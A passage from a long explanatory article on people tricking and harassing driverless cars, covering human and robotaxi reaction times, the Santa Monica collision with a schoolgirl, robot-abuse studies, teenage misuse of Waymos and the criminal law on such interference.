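| Floating crosswalks | No test, but lidar would measure a flat road | Some drivers swerved | People, perhaps some cameras |
| Altered photographs shown for an instant | Fooled most classifiers most of the time | A few more mistakes | Both, but mainly machines |
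| Objects of the wrong size | Classifiers missed them less | People often missed them | Only people |

The list of machine-only tricks is long partly because researchers look for them. When they study altered signs, they usually count an alteration as a success only if people still see the sign correctly, and discard those that confuse everybody. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, six people correctly recognised partly masked pictures, chosen because they fooled models, more than 93% of the time. The researchers took this as confirmation that the pictures were valid tests.

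Nobody seems to search as systematically for signs that confuse drivers but not cars, although a missing sign, like the one in Florida, may well do that.

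## Who copes better with a sudden obstacle, a person or a driverless car?

A driverless car should be able to start braking sooner than a person when somebody appears in front of it. But a careful driver may already have slowed down, so reacting sooner doesn't settle which of them copes better. Both points matter in the case of a nine-year-old girl whom a Waymo hit near a school in January 2026.

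### From seeing to braking

A driver has to notice the danger, realise that carrying on won't work, choose what to do instead and move a foot to the brake. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer model of this sequence. Four of its seven authors work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

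In one simulated run, the car in front brakes suddenly while both cars are doing about 34 mph. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to decide that a new plan is needed and 0.2 seconds to move the foot, a total of 1.4 seconds. The first delay arises because people judge another car's speed from how fast the car seems to grow, and at first it grows too slowly to notice. Over hundreds of runs, the model's braking times closely followed the trend in experiments with real drivers.

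People respond faster when the car in front is close or brakes hard, and slower when it is unclear what is happening. In a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car steered towards the participants' lane, and they typically took between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds to brake or steer. When the car headed straight for them, most crashed. Schumann and colleagues think drivers in this position lose time partly because they expect the other car to return to its own lane.

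Startle can make all this worse. A sudden threat makes people blink and tense up, and some freeze or press the wrong pedal. The 1.4-second figure doesn't include the effects of startle or distraction, although Svärd, Markkula and colleagues note that emergency braking depends on where the driver has been looking. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 metres a second, so a driver who glances at a phone for two seconds travels about 22 metres before starting to react.

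Panic steering is another problem. A driver who jerks the wheel to avoid one thing may hit another, or turn back too sharply and leave the road. The modelled driver made the second mistake in one run, probably because it could compare only a limited number of plans in the time it had. When Schumann and colleagues let it compare ten times as many, its crash rate in the hardest version of the Leeds test fell from 82% to 52%. Faster thinking therefore helps, but the modelled driver still crashed, mainly because it couldn't tell where the other car was going, and a driverless car would have the same difficulty.

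### The machine's own delays

A driverless car doesn't get startled or lose time moving a foot to the brake. Its sensors cover every direction at once, and its lidar and radar measure an object's distance and speed directly, while a human driver judges them partly by how quickly the object appears to grow.

A driverless car still needs time to turn sensor readings into a plan, and its brakes take a moment to take effect. For an experimental collision-warning system, *REACT* (2025) gives an average response time of 35 to 50 milliseconds, less than a twentieth of the modelled driver's 1.4 seconds. But that system only has to issue a warning, so a whole car will take longer to start slowing down.

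Uncertainty probably delays a driverless car more than computing does. At Fowler's crosswalk, for example, the software had to judge whether he meant to cross, and signs of his intention may take a moment to appear.

### What one second is worth

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers before the brakes work plus the distance it covers while braking:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

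Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the rate at which the brakes slow the car. At a city speed of 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, with hard braking on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared, any driver needs 8.9 metres to brake. A person who reacts in 1.4 seconds travels 15.7 metres before braking and needs about 25 metres in total. If a driverless car reacts in 0.4 seconds, which is an assumption and not a published figure, it travels 4.5 metres before braking and needs about 13 metres in total.

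The table applies the same numbers to somebody who steps into the road and stays there.

| Distance to the person | Reaction after 1.4 seconds | Reaction after 0.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | Stops 5 metres short | Stops 17 metres short |
| 20 metres | Hits the person at 18 mph | Stops 7 metres short |
| 10 metres | Hits the person at 25 mph | Hits the person at 15 mph |

The faster reaction makes the most difference in the middle row. At 10 metres both cars hit the person, but the driverless car is moving more slowly, so a severe injury is less likely.

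### Waymo against an ideal driver

Waymo has compared its software with a model of a human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Unlike any real person, this driver is never drunk, tired or looking away, so in that respect it is a higher standard than an average driver.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of human driving in Chandler, Arizona, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They replaced the driver responding to someone else's sudden mistake, first with Waymo's software and then with the NIEON model. In 16 such conflicts, the software prevented 12 crashes and the model prevented 10, while making five of the other six less severe. Overall, the software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%.

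A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, and Waymo ran the test itself. The Robot Report published the same percentages in 2022, so the software tested is at least four years old. The researchers also left out crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Waymo also decides how good the imaginary human driver is. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company can make the test stricter or easier by changing the model's response time, as if picking a quicker or slower person from the population. This isn't necessarily unfair, since any comparison needs a standard. But *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), a study from outside Waymo, reports that the share of crashes a skilled, attentive driver could prevent "strongly depends" on the choice of driver model.

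The best independent evidence comes from a study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. This suggests that the cars are good at stopping for the vehicle in front or at keeping their distance from it.

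The 91% is less precise than it looks because it rests on 64 driverless crashes of all types, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and they relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. The human drivers in the comparison included drunk and distracted ones, so the result doesn't show that a Waymo would do better than an attentive person.

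### The girl in Santa Monica

In an accident that did not involve a prank, an empty Waymo hit a girl crossing the road during the school drop-off in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, describes a collision between a driverless Waymo and a schoolgirl. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of a school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round the front of it and came out quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo, which was doing 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported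 minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

A remote assistance agent in Michigan called emergency services and later directed the car to pull over. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), which the company published within days of the collision, says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the initial speed but gives no impact speed.

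Waymo's figures imply a fairly small difference in reaction time. If both drivers start at 17 mph and brake equally hard, at the rate used above, the gap between an impact at 14 mph and one at 6 mph corresponds to a head start of

$$\frac{6.3^2 - 2.7^2}{2 \times 7 \times 7.6} \approx 0.3 \text{ seconds}$$

with all speeds in metres per second. That is well within the range by which people differ from each other. It would still have mattered to the girl, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed.

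The main objection to Waymo's comparison is that it starts too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that a careful driver would have seen a chaotic school drop-off and slowed down before any child ran out. The comparison can't test this because the NIEON model copies whatever the car was doing before the conflict began, so the imaginary human also arrives at 17 mph. Koopman told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

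The stopping-distance formula supports him. A car that brakes from 17 mph and hits someone at 6 mph would have stopped in time from just under 16 mph, if it had braked equally hard from the same place. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. If the Waymo had still been keeping to that limit, it would probably have stopped short of the girl. A human driver who reacted 0.3 seconds later would have had to be going roughly 12 mph or less to stop in time.

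On the other hand, the speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, so the Waymo was already well below it. Before the NTSB published its account, Koopman had contrasted a careful human with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit", but this car was driving slower than that. Nobody seems to have measured how fast human drivers were passing the same queue that morning, and some may well have been going faster.

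NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash to find out whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school, which is much the same question Koopman asks. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB places it in a queue at a stop sign. Either way, a driver could have seen that children might be getting out.

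Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which might show what the girl was doing before she appeared. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports harsher criticism from local labour leaders, including calls to suspend the service.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a newer model of a human driver based on the work of Schumann and colleagues. Waymo has also released research code for non-commercial use. ReD can represent a driver who anticipates and avoids trouble, so it could in principle answer Koopman's objection. But Schumann and colleagues tested their model only on conflicts between cars, and nobody has yet shown that it slows down outside a school as a careful parent would.

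### When the car behind doesn't stop

A car that stops properly for a pedestrian can still be hit from behind. On August 27, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped at an intersection in Denver, and the car behind it stopped too. A third driver hit the second car and pushed it into the Waymo. Nobody was seriously hurt, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

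The two human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said its car had yielded to a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb and then crossed, but one of the drivers told CBS they hadn't seen anybody crossing. The intersection has no marked crosswalk or stop sign, but Colorado law still requires drivers to yield to pedestrians there. The police cited the third driver for following too closely and found no sign that the Waymo had caused the crash.

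Both accounts could be honest. A driver two cars back may be unable to see a person on the kerb, and so have no warning until the brake lights come on. If two cars are going at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap, in seconds, at least as long as its driver's reaction time. Many people follow more closely than that in town.

This doesn't seem to make driverless cars unusually likely to get hit. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Perhaps Waymo's cars brake early and gently enough on most trips to give people time to react. But the figure covers ordinary driving, in which few stops are emergencies, so it can't show how often a hard stop for a pedestrian leads to a crash. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as involving a pedestrian only if a pedestrian was hit, so a case like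 Denver's would appear among the rear-end crashes.

### If somebody does it on purpose

None of these studies tested people who were trying to provoke a driver. The closest thing to a real example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in January 2020. According to Waymo's account in Insurance Journal (2020), a sedan swerved in front of one of its vans and braked to a full stop on a 45 mph road. The van hit the sedan, and the man driving the van went to hospital. Because he was driving, the crash doesn't show how the software would have responded.

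A car's stopping distance doesn't depend on why someone is in the road, so a faster reaction should protect a prankster who misjudges the gap as much as it protects a child. It won't protect every prankster, and crash statistics are a poor guide to the risk because most people in them were trying not to get hit.

Repetition may affect people and machines differently. Schumann and colleagues describe a Canadian simulator study in which another car pulled out in front of each participant three times. Reaction times and crash rates changed significantly after the first time, apparently because participants had begun to expect the car. A driverless car doesn't need the practice, and the Cybercab in Austin stopped every time a man jumped out at it. But a human driver who had seen him do it once might have driven very slowly or taken another street, and it isn't clear that the Cybercab did anything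 except brake again.

Koopman's point about context applies here too. A human driver who notices a group of teenagers at the kerb, one of them filming, may guess what is coming and slow down. There seems to be no published test of whether a robotaxi would do the same. If it doesn't, its quick reactions will usually still save a teenager who steps out, but it will have to brake harder, leaving the driver behind less time to stop.

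## Does the absence of a driver make people more willing to do it?

The absence of a driver probably makes people more willing to play pranks, but probably not more willing to try to cause a crash. People who would never endanger a driver for fun may see little harm in stopping an empty car, and they don't have to fear an angry driver. But most of the evidence comes from robots in shopping malls and laboratories. Nobody seems to have counted how often people harass the same car with and without a visible driver.

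### Most people aren't murderers

The best-known argument that driverless cars change nothing comes from *Self-Driving Issues*, an xkcd web comic published in February 2018. A character worries that somebody could make self-driving cars crash by painting fake lines on a road or dropping a cut-out of a pedestrian onto a highway. Then he realises that both would work on human drivers too, and asks what is stopping people now. A friend guesses that "most people aren't murderers", and another calls this an underappreciated part of the road safety system.

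Causing a crash has never been hard, so road safety has always depended on almost everyone choosing not to. If would-be killers are rare, they will still be rare when a computer does the driving, and a new software weakness only adds to the many methods they already had. A long list of ways to fool a driverless car is therefore a poor guide to how often people will try. So far, no well-documented prank seems to have made an empty car swerve and crash, which fits this argument.

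explain xkcd's *Self-Driving Issues*, a fan-written commentary on the comic, objects that people and machines are not equally vulnerable, because a fake sign or child might fool software but look obviously fake to a person. That is true of some tricks, but the comic is about who would want to try them, not how well they work.

The comic's argument covers only people who think they might kill someone. Someone who puts a traffic cone in front of an empty robotaxi doesn't need to be willing to kill, and probably doesn't feel like a murderer. Unwillingness to kill doesn't always protect human drivers either. Joseph Koenig said that he and his friends in Colorado hadn't meant to hurt anybody when they threw rocks at cars, but they killed Alexa Bartell.

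Five months before the comic appeared, the motoring writer Jack Baruth argued the opposite in The Truth About Cars' *You Read It Here First* (2017). Some readers of his earlier story about a revolt against self-driving vehicles had replied that attacks on them would be no more common than attacks on ordinary ones. Baruth thought they were wrong because the ethics differ. He calls anyone who endangers a truck driver for fun a psychopath, but says that disabling a driverless truck full of imported clothing is somewhere between vandalism and "economic justice", depending on who is judging.

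Baruth offers no data, but San Francisco's cone protesters behaved roughly as he expected, since they checked that a car was empty before they stranded it. He and the comic can both be right, because the comic is about killing people and he is writing about stopping driverless cars.

### A car that only looked driverless

*Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) reports ten cases of griefing on real streets, ranging from playful to aggressive, over four years and five studies in three countries. The researchers fitted ordinary cars with fake lidar and stickers reading "Driverless Vehicle", and hid the driver under a costume that looked like a car seat. The driver stayed in control throughout, but interviews and video indicated that pedestrians generally believed the car was driving itself.

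In online gaming, griefing means deliberately distressing other players by using the game's rules or physics in ways its designers didn't intend. The term fits pranks that exploit a self-driving car's caution fairly well, since the prankster uses the car's own rule about stopping for people. Moore and colleagues preferred "griefing" to "bullying" because some of the people they saw meant nothing violent or demeaning. The definition fits less well when the car is empty, because there is nobody inside to distress and the people who suffer are its next passenger and whoever is stuck behind it.

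There were ten cases in four years, so most pedestrians probably left the car alone. But because the car looked driverless in every study, nobody can tell from these cases whether people would have behaved better if they had seen a driver. The researchers seem to have expected the behaviour to fade by itself, though they didn't know how long that would take. It still happens six years later.

### Would they do it to a person?

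*Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) directly compared how people treat a human and a robot, though it didn't involve cars. Either a human or a robot offered participants a cookie, in some cases with two dollars added. Nobody mistreated the human, but 21 people stole from the robot and nine touched it uninvited.

The study was designed to test whether people distrust offers that seem too generous. They do, and participants suspected both the robot and the human of hidden motives. The thefts were a side observation, and conscience may explain only part of them. Stealing from a robot is also easier, because a person can shout or grab the thief's arm.

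In an earlier study cited in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024), people judged it wrong to bully either a human or a robot, but less wrong to bully the robot. If people feel the same way about driverless cars, some who would be ashamed to tease a taxi driver might tease a driverless taxi.

On the road, however, the absence of a driver may matter less than what people expect the car to do. In the virtual pizza delivery, the difference between automated cars and human drivers disappeared when the risk was about equal. In Soni and Fox's game of chicken with a real vehicle, having a human on board made some volunteers bolder.

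People sometimes harass self-driving cars even when someone is visible inside. The vans that people attacked in Chandler nearly always had a backup driver, and the men who smashed the windows of Sherman Watson's Waymo in San Francisco almost certainly saw him in the front seat. These were hostile acts, so they don't show how a prankster would behave.

### Nobody to get angry

Someone who jumps in front of a human driver risks an angry reaction. The Autopian, discussing the two men who stopped Amina V.'s Waymo to ask for her number, notes that some human drivers might be tempted to drive forward, whatever the legal consequences. A prankster who picks a driverless car avoids this risk.

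Nishiwaki and colleagues tested whether a machine could bring some of it back. At Kyoto University, 23 children aged seven to nine each spent six minutes at a time in a room with a robot that drove back and forth. When a child stood in its way, one version kept asking the child to move. Three others acted angrier the longer the child stayed. One acted furious, one showed quiet anger and one scolded the child like an annoyed adult. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time to suggest it was a different robot.

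The children blocked the robot an average of 4.65 times when it acted calm and 2.91 times when it acted furious, about 37% less. Quiet anger and scolding made no significant difference. Even when the robot acted furious, the total time children spent in its way didn't fall significantly, apparently because a few kept blocking it for a long time whatever it did.

An assistant had invited each child to stand in front of the robot, so the experiment measured whether children would continue, not whether they would start. Afterwards, 13 of the 23 explained that they were curious about the robot's behaviour or found it amusing, and one was a little amused that it was getting angry at them. Another said, "Robots do not hit, but a person might."

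A robotaxi can sound its horn, but people who know it won't do anything worse may enjoy the noise. An angry human driver deters people partly because they can't be sure how far the driver will go, and no operator could responsibly build that uncertainty into a robotaxi.

### The robot in the shopping mall

Some years earlier, researchers had sent a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2 around a shopping complex in Osaka. If somebody blocked its way, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they refused, it went in the other direction. Children often blocked it on purpose, particularly in groups with no adult nearby. Some went on to punch and kick it. One child called it an idiot eight times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*.

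Over 13 days, the researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Most said they enjoyed abusing it or were curious about how it would react. 74% of the children described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like. About half thought the abuse was stressful or painful for it.

This counts against the simplest explanation for griefing, that people harass machines because nobody is there to hurt. Some of these children apparently wanted a victim who would respond. But the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Those who left it alone may have found it even more human-like, and if so, seeming human protected it to some extent. A robotaxi also looks much less like a person than Robovie does, so a prankster may just want to see whether it will stop.

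The researchers then programmed the robot to avoid abuse. Their model estimated the risk from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the place was and whether the people nearby were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a busier area or a taller person, who was probably an adult. This reduced the abuse, but Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that the robot had to interrupt its work to escape.

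A robotaxi could perhaps avoid a street where people had just been bothering other cars, though the trip would be longer. Once somebody is standing in front of it, a car can't get away nearly as easily as a small robot in a wide corridor can. Having other people nearby would help only if they disapproved of what was happening.

### When people are watching

Bystanders can also encourage this behavior. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* follows nine children from their first approach to a robot, through mild and physical abuse, to severe abuse, and identifies social events that led them to escalate at each stage. According to other work that Nishiwaki and colleagues cite, the abuse becomes very hard to stop once several children are involved. That work recommends preventing the first child from starting.

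Something similar may have happened with adults in San Francisco's Marina District. Shortly before 2 a.m. one night in 2025, a crowd blocked a Waymo and several men climbed on it. People cheered as one jumped off, according to Wang (2025) in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*. The police had to clear the crowd before the car could leave. At one point three Waymos were stuck.

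An online audience can have the same effect on somebody who is alone. Jason Carr filmed his stop-sign T-shirt for viewers, and Mark Rober filmed his painted wall. But people also film pranks on humans, so having an audience is not unique to pranks on driverless cars. Viewers may react differently to the two, because a clip of a frightened driver can make the prankster look cruel, while an empty car braking repeatedly looks silly. That is a guess, since nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of clip.

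An empty car may also give the prankster and viewers the false impression that nobody can get hurt. In Austin, for example, the man who jumped in front of the Cybercab and the driver behind it were both at risk. With no driver in the car, there is one fewer possible victim, and the others are easier to forget. If pranksters thought of those people, the restraint in the comic might apply here too.

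### What residents have against the cars

Some people have reasons beyond boredom for disliking robotaxis. In *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, Nordhoff (2023) analysed 325 comments sent to California's Public Utilities Commission between 2020 and August 2023, when the commission was deciding whether robotaxi companies could charge for rides in San Francisco. A program searched the comments' 2,283 sentences for keywords on each theme. The following themes are the most relevant to hostility in the street.

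| Complaint | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Near misses and other dangerous situations | 76 |
| No driver to communicate with | 76 |
| Blocked or congested streets | 52 |
| Cameras and privacy | 42 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 |
| Testing on the public without consent | 25 |
| Drivers losing their jobs | 19 |
| Nobody to hold accountable | 16 |

The counts are rough. The program found no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes five comments about it, including one from a resident who saw a Cruise car run a stop sign. It found only one sentence praising the cars' safety, but Nordhoff quotes eight favourable comments. One of these came from a pedestrian who liked the cars' "unlimited patience", which pranksters also rely on.

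Two of the complaints are about the missing driver. Cyclists and pedestrians wrote that they look for eye contact before they cross, and that they can at least yell at a human driver. Others objected that the police couldn't ticket a car with nobody in it. These residents resented the absence of a driver in itself, and several called themselves "guinea pigs" in a company's experiment. Someone who feels this way might think it fair to put a cone on the car's bonnet.

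But people who write to a regulator have chosen a lawful way to complain, and Nordhoff didn't ask them whether they had ever interfered with a car. Their comments are better evidence about how bystanders might react to a prank than about who would play one. One resident reported sitting on a bus for 20 minutes behind a stalled robotaxi, and someone who has been through that is perhaps less likely to tell a prankster to stop.

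### Two groups of teenagers and a lot of cameras

However, robotaxis record what happens around them, and many human drivers do not. If cameras deter people, driverless cars should be among the least appealing targets.

Two cases from the summer of 2026 give some idea of how effective the cameras are. In both, teenagers misused a Waymo from inside. Neither case was a trick on the car's driving, because the teenagers didn't deceive the car or make it yield.

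At about 6 p.m. on Friday, June 19, Rojia Shahsavani saw boys sitting on the window ledges of a Waymo in heavy traffic in Santa Monica. One was taking selfies. She thought the boys in the back were about 15 and the one in front about ten, according to ABC7's *Teens seen hanging out of Waymo in busy Santa Monica traffic* (2026). She and other drivers shouted at them to get back in, but they took no notice, and one boy told her he spoke only Italian.

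Shahsavani phoned Waymo while she followed the car. The staff said that they could stop it but that it wasn't in the right place to do so, according to Pearl (2026, *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended*). Waymo had some reason not to stop the car in rush-hour traffic with children hanging out of the windows, but it is less clear why the car couldn't have turned into a side street. Waymo later said that only two of the three minors had sat on the ledges, and only briefly, and that all three had arrived safely. It suspended the account.

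Waymo lets some teenagers ride alone in Phoenix, but elsewhere it requires an adult to accompany anyone under 18. Its staff sometimes interrupt a trip to check, but Pearl reports that they only ask riders to confirm their age, without looking at any document. He also doubts that any punishment from the boys' parents could have made them regret the stunt. Suspending an account seems even less of a deterrent, particularly if the account belongs to somebody else.

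On Monday, July 6, Waymo called the police in San Mateo, near San Francisco, about two 15-year-olds who were drinking in one of its cars and shooting soft water beads out of it. The company had the car pull into a parking lot, where officers detained them. The police said the pair could have got out at any time, according to ABC News' *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026). It was unclear whether they would face charges. The police warned that toy guns can frighten passers-by but gave the teenagers credit for not driving drunk, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo calls police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026).

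It isn't clear whether the cameras caught the pair. Waymo didn't answer when the Associated Press asked how it had found out, and a bystander had photographed them hanging out of the windows. Waymo says its staff may review video after somebody reports a problem and sometimes watch live in urgent cases. In Santa Monica, the first publicly described alarm came from another driver.

A taxi driver would probably have told either group to behave or get out, so the absence of a driver made it easier for both to misbehave. But teenagers also hang out of cars that their friends are driving, and the boys in Santa Monica ignored every adult who shouted at them, so a driver would have needed to do more than object.

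The two cases are weak evidence of how well the threat of punishment works. The San Mateo ride came 17 days after the one in Santa Monica, so the publicity about the suspended account didn't deter everybody. But the two teenagers in San Mateo may not have heard about the suspension, and the news wouldn't have covered anyone who had heard about it and stayed inside the car.

The cases show that a recording deters people only if they expect somebody to act on it. Waymo knows which account booked a ride, so it can at least find the account holder. It has no such record for a stranger who steps off the kerb, and it says it doesn't use facial recognition to identify people with the cameras inside its cars. Waymo also hasn't always wanted to pursue offenders. It preferred not to prosecute in Chandler, and it refused to give Watson the video of the attack on him. For someone outside the car, the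 chance of getting caught may be fairly small, whatever the penalty.

The cameras also draw objections. The San Mateo police's post about the case drew more than 150 comments, and some people asked whether a company should be watching its riders and delivering them to the police. Surveillance was already among the complaints in Nordhoff's study. Using the cameras more aggressively might therefore discourage some pranksters but give other people a reason to dislike the cars.

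### Are teenagers worse than adults?

No available evidence shows that teenagers trick or harass driverless cars more often than adults do. Two rides out of the millions that Waymo gives in a few months can't establish a pattern, even though the summer's headlines fit the stereotype of the "bored teenagers" Baruth worried about in 2017. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents by age and a measure of how often each group encounters the cars, and nobody has published either.

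The mall research doesn't fill the gap, because the children interviewed were between five and nine. The robot was designed to avoid people shorter than 1.4 metres, and most teenagers are taller than that. Nishiwaki and colleagues add that some studies found adults abusing robots too.

Adults were also responsible for most of the best-known incidents on the road. Reports describe grown men in Austin, in the attack on Watson and in the Denver egg-throwing case. This sample may be skewed, since adults are more likely to be out at two in the morning and newspapers may not report a schoolchild who makes a car stop once. But if teenagers caused most of the trouble, they would probably appear in more of the reports.

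## Is it a crime to trick a driverless car?

Tricking a driverless car is usually a crime if it damages something, blocks traffic or puts someone in danger, because ordinary criminal law covers those results. The trick alone is rarely an offence. When a man trapped Waymo's cars in Denver in the autumn of 2026 and threw eggs at them, prosecutors at first thought he hadn't committed a crime.

### The Denver eggs

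Waymo started offering rides in Denver in September 2026. By late November it had counted at least 30 egg attacks on its cars, and one of its investigators had reported seven of them to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The police believe one man with a beard and a ponytail was responsible. He would stop his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, put traffic cones around it so it couldn't leave, and throw eggs at it, sometimes from his own driver's seat.

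The police had photographs and video of him and had traced the Toyota to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing firm that competes with Waymo. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) suggests that he may resent driverless taxis for that reason. That's a fair guess, but nobody had publicly identified him or asked him about his motive.

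Matt Jablow, a spokesman for Denver's district attorney, told The Denver Post, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Waymo replied that it had taken cars out of service and paid to clean them. Tangermann puts the cleaning bill at roughly $2,000 in total, while Stumpf writes "up to $2,000", which could also mean the price for each car. The total seems more likely, since it comes to about $67 for each of the 30 attacks.

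A car covered in egg still works, but its owner has to pay somebody to wash it. Courts could reasonably disagree about whether that is damage. Jablow's explanation also leaves out the cones. Blocking a street can be an offence even if the blocked car isn't harmed. Perhaps the prosecutors thought the cars hadn't held up other traffic long enough to matter, but his published remarks don't address this.

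Jablow also told the news site Denverite that prosecutors were collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way "to make this behavior stop". On December 3, Stumpf reported that officials were still investigating whether the man had committed a crime.

A case is much easier to make when there is damage, as one in San Francisco shows. In August 2025, prosecutors there charged a 45-year-old man with three counts of vandalism with damage above $400 and one with damage below $400, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). They based the smaller count partly on his earlier vandalism convictions and planned to ask the court to hold him until trial.

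### What prosecutors have to prove

The details differ from state to state, but four kinds of offence cover most of what people do to driverless cars.

A property damage charge requires damage to something that somebody owns. The owner can be a company, so it doesn't matter whether anybody is in the car. Obstruction laws protect everyone's use of the road, so they don't require a particular victim, though a case is stronger if somebody was actually stuck. Endangerment usually requires a person at risk, even if that person isn't hurt. Assault requires a person whom the accused hit, tried to hit or made afraid of immediate violence, so tricking an empty car can't be an assault on the car.

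| Offence | Empty car, clear street | Rider inside | Traffic behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | Yes, if there is damage | Same | Same, plus any damage to other cars |
| Obstruction | Doubtful if nobody is held up | Stronger | Strongest |
| Endangerment | Difficult, unless the prankster endangers somebody on foot | Possible | Possible, if a crash is likely |
| Assault | No | Yes, if the rider faces threats or violence | Only if somebody threatens or attacks the other drivers |

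These are general tendencies, not the rules of any one state, but they suggest why Denver's prosecutors had a hard time. Press accounts of the eggings mention no injuries or frightened riders, which leaves property damage and obstruction as possible charges.

Having a passenger in the car should change the case a great deal, but police records don't always reflect that. San Francisco police recorded the attack on a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson as malicious mischief, which is a property offence, although he thought the attackers would kill him. The attack he described seems to fit assault at least as well as vandalism. Deliberately trapping someone in a car may also amount to unlawful imprisonment.

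Traffic behind the car makes blame harder to assign. Westword reported that after the chain collision in Denver in August, police cited the driver who had been following too closely. If the pedestrian had stepped out just to make the Waymo brake, that driver would still have been too close, but the pedestrian might have shared the blame.

### The road sign in Dorset

In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to cause danger to road users. A person commits it by intentionally putting something on a road, or interfering with a vehicle or traffic sign, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Nobody has to get hurt. A danger of serious damage to property is enough, and in principle that property could be an empty robotaxi.

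The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v D* (2006) explains how to judge that danger. One night in Dorset, a boy of 16 and a friend moved a road sign into a traffic lane. A car later crashed just beyond it, killing the two women inside. The car had been going well over the speed limit, and other drivers had passed the sign without difficulty. The youth court judge dismissed the case because a careful driver at the correct speed would have been safe.

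The High Court held that the judge had asked the wrong question. A reasonable person knows that many motorists drive badly, and should realise that an obstruction could contribute to a crash even if bad driving is the main cause. Prosecutors also didn't need to prove that the sign had caused the crash, because the offence is creating the danger. The court ordered a fresh hearing before a different judge.

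No driverless car was involved, but the reasoning applies easily to one. Even if a robotaxi brakes correctly for a prankster and an attentive driver behind it stops in time, the prankster could still be guilty, because a reasonable person would expect some drivers to be too close or looking at their phones. It would be much harder to convict somebody who put a cone in front of an empty car on a deserted street, unless the charge was obstruction.

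### What Parliament added

In January 2022 the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advise on law reform, reported on automated vehicles. They considered interference such as hacking, spray-painting sensors and standing in front of a car to obstruct it. They concluded that most of it was already criminal, so they proposed only fairly small changes.

One gap the commissions found was that a group of people in England and Wales could apparently pick up an automated pizza delivery vehicle and leave it on top of a bus shelter without committing an offence. The law against taking vehicles without consent didn't cover vehicles that nobody could ride in or control from on board, so the commissions recommended extending it to all motor vehicles. Scottish law already covered the prank.

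The commissions also wanted a more serious version of the section 22A offence for cases in which interference leads a driverless car to kill or seriously injure somebody. Prosecutors could already charge manslaughter after a death, as prosecutors in Florida did over the missing stop sign, but the commissions thought the English rules on manslaughter were too uncertain for these cases.

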